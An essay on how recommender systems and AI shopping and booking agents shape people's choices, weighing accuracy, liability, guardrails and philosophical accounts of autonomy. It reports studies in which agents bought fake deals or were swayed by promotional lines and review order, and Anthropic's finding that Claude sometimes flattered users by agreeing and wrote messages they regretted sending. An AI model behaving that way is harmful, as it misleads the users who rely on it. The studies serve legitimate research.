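In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, explains how a system could predict people's choices accurately and still leave them bored. He published the model behind this argument as "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. He assumes that people enjoy a style more as they get to know it, then less once they have heard too much of it.

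Suppose a listener rates disco 6 out of 10. She would rate hip-hop 3 on first hearing, 5 after ten songs and 8 after thirty. If the service stops its test after ten songs, the results will correctly show that she prefers disco, and the service will drop hip-hop and play disco until she tires of it. Knight points out that platforms usually run such tests for weeks or months, while tastes develop over years.

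Planning further ahead would address that problem, but a platform can also go wrong by treating her listening as evidence of a fixed taste, which ignores the effect of its past recommendations. Its model may predict perfectly how fast she tires of each style but leave out the fact that the platform's playlists are tiring her. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, and it closely resembles performative stability.

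In the model, moderate errors can make listeners better off by playing them less overplayed music and more unfamiliar music, but too many errors make them worse off. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, stresses that the model contains no data on actual subscribers, so it doesn't show that Spotify or Netflix bores its users. Researchers could test Knight's prediction that listeners will tire of engagement-driven playlists faster than of playlists made by people.

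A service can offer variety without making mistakes. Salvador reports that Spotify tested a podcast recommender designed to look beyond people's habits. According to the company, the recommender increased discovery of new shows by up to 14.3 per cent. This suggests that a short-term test can favour exploration, at least for podcasts, though more discovery doesn't prove that people were happier months later.

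### When an influence is illegitimate

A system is not objectionable merely because it changes what people want. Friends, advertisers and habit shaped people's tastes long before software did, and Carroll and colleagues add teachers, therapists and political campaigners to the list. Knight even counts friends as part of the remedy, because a friend who insists on a film you would never have picked may introduce you to something you come to love.

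Unlike a friend, a predictive system can try many approaches on millions of people and keep the ones that change their behaviour, while each person sees only the result. This makes its influence harder to notice and resist, but not necessarily harmful.

Comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system shows how much it influenced someone, but not whether that influence was acceptable. Even without the system, Bob might have found the conspiracy videos through a cousin. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence looks desirable. Suppose the videos are piano lessons that Bob dislikes at first and later loves. If he signed up knowing that the first months would be dull, he wanted this change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express such preferences about how one's own preferences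 should change, yet these seem to matter most here.

Under a reasonable test, an influence is illegitimate if it works only because the person doesn't know what the system is changing or why, or if it continues against her objections. The piano lessons pass. A friend who argues openly for a film also passes, since the listener can refuse. Alice's assistant fails if its soothing words would stop working once she knew they were meant to raise her satisfaction score. Some advertising also fails, and it isn't legitimate just because advertisers have always done it.

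Bob's case shows why later approval isn't enough. He objected to the videos and dropped his objection only because the system had changed him, so his original objection should still count. But when people change their minds for reasons unrelated to the system, their earlier wishes should not bind them.

The test is hardest to apply to gradual narrowing that nobody intended. A listener can't object to a change she hasn't noticed, so a service that has evidence of one should tell her and offer a way to reverse it. The traveller's assistant could point out that in nine of its last ten lists, the top flight left before 8 a.m., and ask whether she wants that to continue. It should give her March request full weight if her meetings now start earlier, but less if its lists have got her used to early flights.

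## What happens when a system makes the choice

An assistant that only lists flights lets the traveller notice that the top one leaves at six. If she delegates the booking, she may not find out until the confirmation arrives, and a wrong prediction that would only have irritated her for a moment costs her the price of a ticket. But advice has a weakness too, because people can ignore it when it is right.

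### Adviser, coach or delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a trading game in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips whose values differed from player to player, and nobody could see the others' values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. Players' pay depended partly on how much value they had gained after nine turns.

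Each group played three games, each with a different assistant, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. Players could choose on each turn whether to use the assistant.

The table shows which assistant people said they would want in another game, and how much groups gained when they had access to each one. Gains are in percentage points of the most a group could have earned, compared with earlier groups that had no AI and earned 54 per cent of that maximum.

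| Assistant | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | – |

Taken alone, the delegate's result is statistically significant. If the delegate made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time (p = 0.033). But the researchers tested three assistants, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that delegation helped is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

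Zhu and colleagues think the adviser and coach helped less because people overrode good proposals. Players who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29 per cent of the time, and more often made the trade smaller than larger. Only 31 per cent of players changed their offer after hearing from the coach. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96 per cent of the time.

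This is probably only part of the explanation. Accepted trades that came from the adviser's proposals were about as numerous as the delegate's and worth almost as much (3.20 against 3.29 in the game's units). The larger difference was in trades that people proposed without help, which were worth 2.68 in games with the adviser and 3.11 in games with the delegate. The delegate's offers may have improved the trading for everyone, but the people who chose to play unaided in those games may also have been better bargainers. Time pressure mattered too, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took about ten of them to answer, which left less time to consider its advice.

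The players' preference for the adviser was understandable. The researchers had not told them that the AI traded better than most people, and Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment suggests that people are poor at judging which agent knows them better. Many players also said they liked staying in control, which may be valuable in itself.

The result is hard to apply elsewhere because the game fixed what each player should want. The delegate received the exact value of every chip, so any change that lowered a player's earnings was a mistake by definition. Nobody can give a booking agent a list of what an hour's sleep or a window seat is worth to the traveller, so a traveller who overrides the agent's choice may be correcting its mistake. Even in the game, people tended to offer equal swaps, such as one chip for one chip. These offers counted as wasteful under the game's scoring, but a reputation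 for fairness can be worth more than a few chips to colleagues who have to work together again.

### What shopping agents respond to

Tests of shopping agents usually have the opposite problem, because no real buyer's wishes determine which purchase is right, but they can still show what influences an agent's choices. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models put one of two similar products in the basket of a simulated online shop. Over more than 80,000 trials, they varied the products' prices, ratings and order, and added lines such as "This product is a best seller!" They also had 30 people make 50 of these choices each.

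A higher customer rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, though this effect could be due to chance. It made 15 of the 17 models between 21 and 81 points more likely to do so. When the two products had the same price and rating, a promotional line shifted the choices of 14 models by about 10 to 62 points. The most effective line said the product was a top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. One small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, nearly always chose whichever product it had viewed first.

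An agent that knows nothing about the buyer has good reason to pick the better-rated product, so a strong response to ratings is not necessarily a fault. People clicking through 50 choices for a small fee may also not have looked closely. The responses to promotional lines and viewing order are more worrying, because any seller can write a promotional line and viewing order has nothing to do with the product.

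When Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user was on a tight budget, the agents chose mainly on price and largely ignored everything else, instead of weighing the options more finely. An agent that treated a dislike of long layovers the same way could overspend for a traveller who would pay £30 to avoid one but not £300.

All of these models are now old, but Wharton Generative AI Labs, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found similar effects in a later test. In August 2026, the group published the results of about 26,000 simulated purchases by six models, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI幫買東西，一句偏好改了選擇* (林, 2026). The models chose among pictures of eight sports watches. The researchers then added screenshots from Reddit, Wirecutter and another review site, each recommending a different watch. For some models, one screenshot was enough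 to change the purchase. Reordering the same three screenshots, or showing them one at a time instead of together, could also change it.

In another part of the test, one watch cost $29.99 and had a perfect rating, while the others cost at least $359 and had lower ratings. The researchers then added one remembered fact about the user, "I love hiking". Most models moved towards a Garmin watch suited to hikers, and Claude Opus 4.8 switched to it in about three-quarters of its runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept buying the cheap watch, although review screenshots could still change its choice.

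The order of the reviews contains no information about the watches, so a purchase that depends on it is unreliable whatever the buyer wants. The buyer's hobby, however, is relevant. A keen hiker might be delighted with the Garmin, but someone who mentioned hiking in an unrelated conversation might be horrified to have spent 12 times as much. A sensible agent would have asked which was the case, but the simulation had no buyer who could answer.

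Some of the choices agents make would be mistakes for almost any buyer. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37 per cent of 6,156 shopping trips. Only Claude Opus never did, so the risk depends heavily on the model. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes a test of eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price, such as the price per 100 grams, when their instructions were vague and inspecting product details carried an artificial cost. People also skip the small print when checking it takes effort, but avoiding that effort is one of the main reasons to use an agent.

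### Why fewer mistakes can cost more

Harari says that a machine need only be "better than the average human" for people to rely on it. But an agent can be right more often than a person and still leave her worse off, because some mistakes cost much more than others. What matters is

average loss per choice = chance of a mistake × average cost of a mistake.

Suppose the traveller makes a mistake in 10 per cent of her bookings, usually by overpaying, and each mistake costs her £20. An agent makes mistakes in only 5 per cent of its bookings, but its mistakes, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, cost £100 each.

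| Who books | Chance of a mistake | Cost of each mistake | Average loss per booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller | 10% | £20 | £2 |
| The agent | 5% | £100 | £5 |

The agent is right more often than she is, but she loses two and a half times as much overall when it chooses. To do as well as she does, it would have to cut its error rate to 2 per cent or make less serious mistakes. This difference doesn't appear in a match rate, which counts a wrong seat and a wrong week as one miss each.

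Delegating could still be sensible. If she would pay £10 to avoid spending an evening comparing flights, the time she saves is worth more than the extra £3 in losses.

Rare disasters are harder to account for. If one booking in a thousand went so wrong that it cost £10,000, this would add £10 to the average loss. Yet a trial of 100 bookings would have about a 90 per cent chance of including no such disaster (0.999¹⁰⁰). A person can therefore use an agent for years without learning how dangerous it is. Developers can run many more trials, but these will include only the kinds of disaster they have thought to simulate.

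### When millions of agents make the same mistake

People's booking mistakes are mostly unrelated. One traveller misreads a date and another forgets a passport. Copies of the same agent are more likely to fail together, because they share a model and often the same instructions.

Suppose a million people each let an agent book one flight a month, and it makes mistakes in 5 per cent of bookings. If the mistakes are independent, between 49,000 and 51,000 people will have a bad booking in almost any month. Now suppose the agent works perfectly for 19 months, then misreads a new date format in the twentieth and books everyone on the wrong day. The average is still 50,000 mistakes a month, but they all happen at once. Airlines could rebook 50,000 passengers spread over a month, but not a million in the same week, and the agent's maker might not be able to afford the refunds.

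When all copies of an agent share a fault, the resulting million complaints are hard to miss and a single correction can fix the problem for everyone, which is never possible with scattered human mistakes. Shared faults are more dangerous when nobody notices them, as with a habit of paying £10 too much. Sellers also have more reason to look for shared faults, since a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

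Some evidence suggests that different agents behave alike. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* describes tests by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and The Prompting Company. When one agent picked a product, at least one of the others also picked it 73 per cent of the time, though more specific requests changed some choices. The agents may agree because the product is the best one. Even so, switching to another company's agent may protect buyers less than they would expect. Agreement could also narrow buyers' tastes and send a crowd of them to one small hotel.

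### Who answers for a mistake

If a human travel agent books the wrong week, the client can demand her money back from the agency. Software can't pay compensation, so the loss must fall on the user, the company that made the agent, or the seller. Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) reports from a June conference panel that liability was one of the major unsolved questions holding back shopping agents. Security rules, missing technical standards and retailers' policies also made it hard for agents to complete purchases for customers. Zhu and colleagues add that uncertainty about blame gives professionals a good reason not to delegate important negotiations, even to an agent that bargains well.

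Courts have begun to settle the simpler cases. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for travel after a death in the family. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the chatbot belonged to the seller and only gave information. A case in which the buyer's agent misreads an accurate website is harder, because the seller has done nothing wrong.

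One reasonable principle comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. If the traveller typed the wrong date, she should pay. If she typed the right date and the agent misread it, its maker should pay, because she had no practical way to prevent the error. A shop that posts a fake deal should pay for the resulting loss. The principle gives less guidance on the hiking watch, where the user was vague, the agent guessed and the seller was honest. Applying it also requires a record of what the user asked for and what the agent saw, which only the agent's maker may have.

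### Whose interests the agent serves

A mistake that costs the buyer money often makes money for somebody else. In an article for the University at Buffalo (2026), a law professor notes that the software company Salesforce promotes AI agents that can "effortlessly upsell". Mastercard reports that its shopping assistant turns 15 to 20 per cent more shoppers into buyers than ordinary search does. Some of those extra buyers may have found something they wanted and would otherwise have missed, but sales figures don't distinguish them from people who bought something they didn't need.

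Delegation makes this conflict harder to detect. A traveller using a site that puts an airline's flight first because the airline pays it can still scroll down and see a cheaper one. If an agent books the flight for her, she never sees the cheaper flight, and the booking may be good enough that she has no reason to look.

An agent can favour particular sellers even if nobody has paid for the preference. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents favoured items from some sources over items from other sources that met the same requirements, and that these preferences sometimes coincided with worse choices. Giving the agents missing information about the items and prompting them to reconsider their assumptions about sources reduced the effect, but these measures help only if someone has looked for the bias.

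Consumer Reports' *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit* describes an effort with Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab to define "loyalty by design". Agents that met this standard would disclose their incentives, manage conflicts of interest and let users take their recorded preferences to a competitor. Testers would also measure how customers fared. This measurement is the most useful requirement, because few people read disclosures. A tester could offer an agent the same flights twice, changing only which airline pays the agent's maker a commission. If the bookings changed, that would show the agent was not working solely for the traveller.

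### What people would hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 possible uses of agents. The uses covered nine areas: the home, work, travel, physical health, mental health, learning, creative work, communication and personal finance. Each person rated one use from each area, so each use received about 58 ratings.

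People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than physical health, mental health and professional work. They were more willing if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less willing if they thought delegating the task would make their lives less fulfilling. Worries about privacy differed greatly between areas, but they did not predict willingness once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

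In written answers, many respondents wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept some oversight or the final say. This fits the bargaining experiment, where more than twice as many people preferred the adviser as preferred the delegate. But the survey described imaginary agents, and people may answer differently after a real one has saved them time or made a serious mistake.

The respondents' preferences only partly follow how serious a mistake would be. Caution about medicine makes sense, since a wrong dose can do permanent harm. Communication is riskier than it looks, because nobody can unsend a tactless message to a friend, while many hotel bookings are easy to cancel.

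### Limits on what an agent may do

Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told CBS News that there were not yet enough guardrails for people to feel comfortable with agents buying things on their own. Designers can use several kinds of guardrails, each suited to different choices.

| Rule | What the agent may do | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Prepare a purchase, then wait for a yes | Costly choices that are hard to undo | People may approve without reading |
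| Spending limit | Buy anything below a set amount | Frequent small purchases | A cheap purchase can still be a bad one |
| Veto window | Act after a delay unless the user objects | Choices that can wait | Silence may mean she hasn't seen the message |
| Evidence check | Buy only if the product information settles the user's main concern | Purchases with one clear requirement | The check itself can be wrong |

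The same arithmetic determines whether approval is worthwhile. Suppose the agent makes mistakes in 5 per cent of bookings, and checking a booking takes £2 worth of the traveller's time and catches four out of five mistakes. If each mistake costs £100, checking saves an average of £4 per booking (0.05 × 0.8 × £100), so it is worthwhile. If each mistake costs £20, checking saves only 80 pence, so she should let the agent book without her approval. Checking breaks even when a mistake costs £50.

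That suggests a spending limit of £50, but the price of a purchase is a poor measure of what a mistake would cost. A £300 ticket that she can cancel for free puts little at risk if she reads the confirmation in time, while a £30 ticket for the wrong day might make her miss a meeting worth thousands. Fake deals are often cheap enough to fall under any limit, and an agent can also run up a large bill through many small purchases. A better rule would cap the agent's monthly spending and require it to ask before buying anything she can't return or cancel.

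Zhu and colleagues favour a veto window. The agent would show the proposed deal and its reasons, then go ahead after a set time unless the user stopped it. They did not test this, and they warn that someone who feels obliged to check every message will save little effort. If they are right that people's interference wasted the adviser's good proposals, a veto would still allow some interference, though probably less than requiring approval does, because a player would have to act to stop a trade rather than to approve it. For flights, the window has to be short, since the fare may rise while the agent waits.

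*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) presents a way to interrupt the user only when the evidence is weak. A shopping agent is instructed to complete a purchase and avoid bothering the user. A second, cheaper model receives only the user's main concern and the product information, not those instructions, and judges whether the information gives positive evidence that the product resolves the concern. If it doesn't, the agent can no longer buy and has to ask the user for confirmation.

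Suppose the traveller mainly wants to avoid long layovers, and the listing for a cheap fare doesn't say how long the stop is. An agent instructed to complete the purchase might buy the ticket anyway, while the second model would make it ask her first. It is sensible not to give the instruction to buy to the model that checks the evidence, much as companies have one employee place orders and another approve the payments. But the second model checks only the concern it was given, so it would not stop the agent from booking a flight with no layover that leaves on her daughter's birthday.

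The man in Harari's example who asks Google whether to marry doesn't need any of these rules, because no agent can carry out that choice for him. He has to propose and his boyfriend has to accept, so he always has an approval step. But it protects him only if he is willing to disagree with Google's advice.

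## Whether handing over choices costs people their autonomy

Suppose Google's forecasts are accurate and its owners want only what is good for the man who asks it about marriage, so he has no reason to disagree with it. Unlike an unconscious patient, he could decide for himself. If he still loses something by following Google's recommendation, mistakes and bad motives can't explain the loss. The obvious candidate is autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own reasons and choices. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires, and therefore about which choices he can hand over without losing it.

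### Choosing as exercise

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two arguments for letting people choose for themselves. The first is that each person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider does. That argument would fail if a system knew her better. The second, in chapter 3, is that people use their judgement only when they choose, and that judgement, like a muscle, grows with use. This argument doesn't depend on who knows best. Mill considered someone who is "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without using his judgement, and asked what he would be worth as a human being.

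Mill's comparison with muscles also suggests a reply. People can stay fit without carrying every load themselves, so his argument requires only that they make enough demanding choices to exercise their judgement. He was attacking blind obedience to custom, and he thought it absurd to ignore what other people had learned from experience. Someone who asks a good adviser, thinks about the answer and then accepts it has used her judgement.

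In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of her own life. Autonomy, on his account, requires the ability to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but he is not autonomous because he has no important choices.

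On Raz's view, it therefore matters which choices an assistant takes over. An assistant that orders the detergent gives its user more time to make the choices that shape her life, such as her career. If it picks her career and lets her choose the colour of her office chair, her position is closer to that of the man in the pit.

### Deciding is not forecasting

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes people's predictions about what they will do from their decisions about what to do. Evidence about the past can support a prediction, but a decision depends on the reasons for and against each option. Suppose a friend in Madrid is getting married, and the traveller's assistant correctly forecasts a 90 per cent chance that she will stay at home. The forecast gives her no reason to stay, and if she let it settle the matter, she would be treating herself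 like a stranger whose behaviour she can only observe.

Moran borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre about a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. Back at the gaming table, he can treat his resolution as evidence of what he will do, as a psychologist might. But the resolution has force only if he keeps to it, which he can't do just by studying it.

However, people should sometimes consider forecasts of their own behaviour when making a decision. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) imagined Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a certain book but would never get round to writing the review if he agreed. They concluded that he should decline so that the editor can ask somebody else. Other philosophers answer that he should accept and write the review, since nothing is stopping him. The two sides disagree about when a person may treat his own weakness as a given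 in deciding what to do.

An adviser can also give the traveller a reason to go, such as "You would enjoy the wedding and regret missing it", rather than predict her choice. Moran's distinction therefore counts mainly against systems that choose whatever they predict a person would choose, and much less against systems that recommend what would be good for her.

Choosing for oneself still matters when the result depends on the person's own commitment. Google's forecast that the marriage has an 87 per cent chance of success must include an estimate of how hard the man will try when it becomes difficult. He can't treat his effort as settled, because it is up to him. Proposing means committing to try, and nobody else can make that commitment for him.

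### Depending on a kind master

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) revived the old idea that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do. Pettit calls this power domination. A slave with a kind master may do as she likes every day, but only while the master remains kind. On this view, a system's benevolence isn't enough to make its users free, because they depend on its owners staying benevolent, and the owners could change the software overnight.

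The legal philosopher John Danaher calls rule by algorithm "algocracy". In a 2016 paper, he argued that public decisions can lose legitimacy when they rest on algorithms that citizens can't understand, even if the results are good, because people can no longer take a meaningful part in the decisions. In 2020 he applied the republican idea to everyday life, suggesting that many small dependencies, such as relying on one app for a route to work and another for a diet, could add up to "algorithmic micro-domination". He also thought the same tools could make people freer in other ways.

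The best reply to the republican objection is that dependence amounts to domination only if nobody can check the more powerful party. Patients depend on surgeons, but surgeons answer to courts and licensing boards, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. A user has similar protection if she can see why her assistant made a choice, take her records to a competitor and claim compensation for losses. With these protections, the objection supports rules for AI companies but gives her no reason to go back to booking her own flights. But these checks work only if somebody has the judgement to tell when the assistant has gone wrong.

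### Whether unused judgement decays

Brendan McCord, in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, describes how people's judgement might weaken as they defer to systems that choose well. Deferring becomes more sensible as a system improves, but a person who defers more gets less practice at choosing and falls further behind the system. She gradually loses the ability to tell when she should opt out, even though she always can.

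Researchers have measured something like the loss of practice in skilled work:

- Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students mathematics problems. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.
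- Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the change to 22.4 per cent after it.
- Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one.

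The Polish study compared two periods, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. The other two were randomized experiments, but they show that people learned less, not that they lost skills they already had. McCord also cites Becker and colleagues (2025), who found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools although they had expected to save time. This is evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, which could lead them to rely on it too much, but it does not show that the programmers' skills had declined. AI tools have also improved greatly since then.

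All these studies used tasks with right answers. None tested whether people who let a system choose their purchases or plans become worse at working out what they want. McCord's account of decay is plausible, but nobody has measured how fast the decay happens or how many choices a person must give up before it starts.

Losing some skills is also harmless. Few people can navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation has made that skill unnecessary for most of them. The traveller could forget how to compare fares without becoming less able to run her life. She would lose much more if she could no longer tell whether a journey was worth making.

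### The case for handing choices over

People handed over choices long before software could make them. A patient lets a surgeon decide where to cut, a client lets a lawyer draft the contract, and a tenant pays the rent by standing order instead of deciding to pay it each month. Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) helps explain why this seldom looks like a loss of autonomy. Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and habits, and to endorse or change them. A monk who has thought hard about a life of obedience and chosen it can be autonomous even though his abbot plans his day.

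People can even exercise their autonomy by limiting their own later choices. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The bank customers in the Philippines who locked up their savings had a similar purpose, as did the traveller who told her assistant in January to refuse early flights.

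Delegation also saves time and attention. The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilization advances as people increase the number of important things they can do without thinking about them. If an assistant saves the traveller four hours a month on flights and shopping, she can spend that time deciding whether to change jobs. The assistant may also choose better than she would. In the bargaining game, groups appeared to gain most when the AI traded for people.

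Even Mill denied that anyone could be free to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Delegation is easiest to defend when the person can take the choice back. Odysseus's arrangement lasted only until the ship had passed the Sirens. A person may have the right to end an arrangement but be unable to do so in practice, for example if the company the traveller wants to leave owns the only record of her preferences.

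### Sunstein's choice engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, thinks AI can improve people's choices while leaving them free to choose. *Brave new world?* (Sunstein, 2025) describes "choice engines", tools that ask people about themselves and what they want, then recommend one or more options. Someone might ask one for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a battery.

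Choice engines vary in how paternalistic they are, meaning how much they steer or restrict people for their own good. One that lists suitable pension plans need not be paternalistic at all. Sunstein calls an engine moderately paternalistic if it puts obstacles in the way of bad choices, for example by showing an "Are you sure?" prompt before an employee picks a plan with high fees. A highly paternalistic engine would forbid that plan or make it extremely hard to choose. Sunstein wants people to keep a great deal of freedom because they care about different things.

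His main example is buying a car. He cites Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2021), who found that buyers weigh a dollar of future fuel costs, in today's value, like only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Such a buyer would pay at most $390 more for a car that saves $1,000 in fuel. Inattentive buyers may ignore a label that lists fuel costs. A choice engine could rank cars by their total cost to a buyer, based on how far she says she drives.

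Personal advice could also avoid a common fault of general warnings. Calorie labels, for example, seem to affect people with good self-control more than people without it, so they may be least useful to those who most need help. An engine could leave people with good self-control alone.

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity as well as make people better off. He calls for legal safeguards because companies could use the engines to manipulate buyers and the engines may have biases of their own. McCord's objection, in the Cosmos Institute essay, applies even to an unbiased engine that manipulates no one. He quotes Sunstein's remark that in *On Liberty* the words "are epistemic, but the music is romantic". McCord thinks Sunstein addresses only Mill's epistemic claim, that choosers know best, and neglects what choosing does for the chooser.

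McCord also asks who decides whether something like a love of fast cars is a bias or a preference. Economists face the same difficulty when they try to correct people's choices. The problem is worse if the engine's advice shapes the tastes its later advice is based on.

Sunstein has a good answer for fuel costs. A buyer can check the sums, and one who has seen them and still wants the sports car has made no mistake that the engine needs to correct. No such sum exists for a career. An engine that classed a young painter's love of painting as impatience would be replacing her values with its designers' values.

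### What people hand over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how people give up their own judgement in practice, based on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, published the paper in January 2026, and two of the four researchers worked there.

They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions go against those values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause such harm. Their method had four stages:

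1. A small model discarded conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential harm.
3. Where the rating was moderate or severe, Claude also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret.
4. Software grouped similar conversations and summarized the groups, so that researchers could study them without reading private messages.

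More than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose test on a scale with only four levels. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
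| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 17,000 in the bottom row alone. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

In the most common pattern in the bottom row, people asked what to say to a partner or relative and Claude wrote the whole message, sometimes with instructions on when to send it. Some users sent these messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs of actions that went against people's values in 0.018 per cent of conversations. The true figure may be higher, since someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude.

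"It wasn't me" is close to Raz's idea of authorship, because the complaint is that the words belonged to someone else. But many of these messages also led to quarrels or rejection, and nobody knows how many of the senders would have disowned a message that had worked.

The study is weaker evidence about an accurate and benevolent assistant, because much of the potential harm came from errors. Conversations most often threatened people's beliefs when Claude flattered them by agreeing. But people handed over their choices willingly. Anthropic describes the pattern as "people voluntarily ceding" their agency, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting".

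Users' ratings would not have revealed the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Potentially disempowering conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether Claude, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

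### Groceries, a career and a vote

In his later work on authority, Raz argued that a person generally does well to follow an authority if this helps her act on her own reasons better than deciding for herself would. The exception is a matter where deciding for herself is more important than deciding correctly. An accurate and benevolent system meets the first condition by assumption, so the remaining question is which choices fall under the exception.

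The autonomy objection seldom applies to groceries. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which sets out when using AI to help people wrongs them, makes an exception for choices too insignificant to affect their real freedom or their idea of a good life. Moran's distinction hardly matters either, because a family that buys oats every week usually has the same reason to buy them again. Some shopping does express a conviction, such as a decision to give up meat, but the shopper can make that decision a standing instruction. A cook who loves choosing fish at the market has a good reason to keep that choice, and nobody is asking her to give it up.

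Careers are a harder case, though some evidence favours outside help even here. The economist Steven Levitt invited people who were undecided about a choice, such as whether to quit a job, to let a coin toss on a website decide, and more than 20,000 tosses followed. People whose toss favoured a change were more likely to make it, and on important decisions they reported being happier six months later. If a coin toss can help, accurate advice should help more. But these people were already undecided, had volunteered, and were free to ignore the result, as many did.

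Suppose a system correctly forecasts that a student would be more satisfied as a nurse than as an architect. She should take the forecast seriously as evidence, but she has good reason to make the decision herself. Satisfaction may not be what she most wants from her work. She will also spend decades giving her patients and herself reasons for what she does, and knowing that a system picked her career will not help her through a bad year. Finally, working out why she wants to be a nurse is practice for later choices, such as whether to specialize.

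The Claude study found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in under 1 per cent of conversations about education and career. Work and career were the second most common subject, after relationships, when people handed over actions, so the low rate may partly reflect how many of the education and career conversations were about schoolwork.

The usual argument for delegation is weak when the choice is a vote. One ballot almost never decides an election, so a voter gains little for herself by having software choose more wisely. She does save time, but many people already save it by following a party or a newspaper. People used Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a website that compares a voter's opinions with the parties' positions and leaves the decision to the voter, more than 20 million times before the 2021 election.

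Suppose a system could predict every citizen's vote perfectly, and a government replaced the election with a count of the predictions. The same party would win, at least the first time. But citizens would have less reason to argue and inform themselves, so later predictions would increasingly reflect opinions that nobody had examined. The republican objection is also strongest here, because elections let people remove those who hold power over them, and whoever ran the system would control the means of removal. Citizens who distrusted the system couldn't switch to another, as they could with a supermarket.

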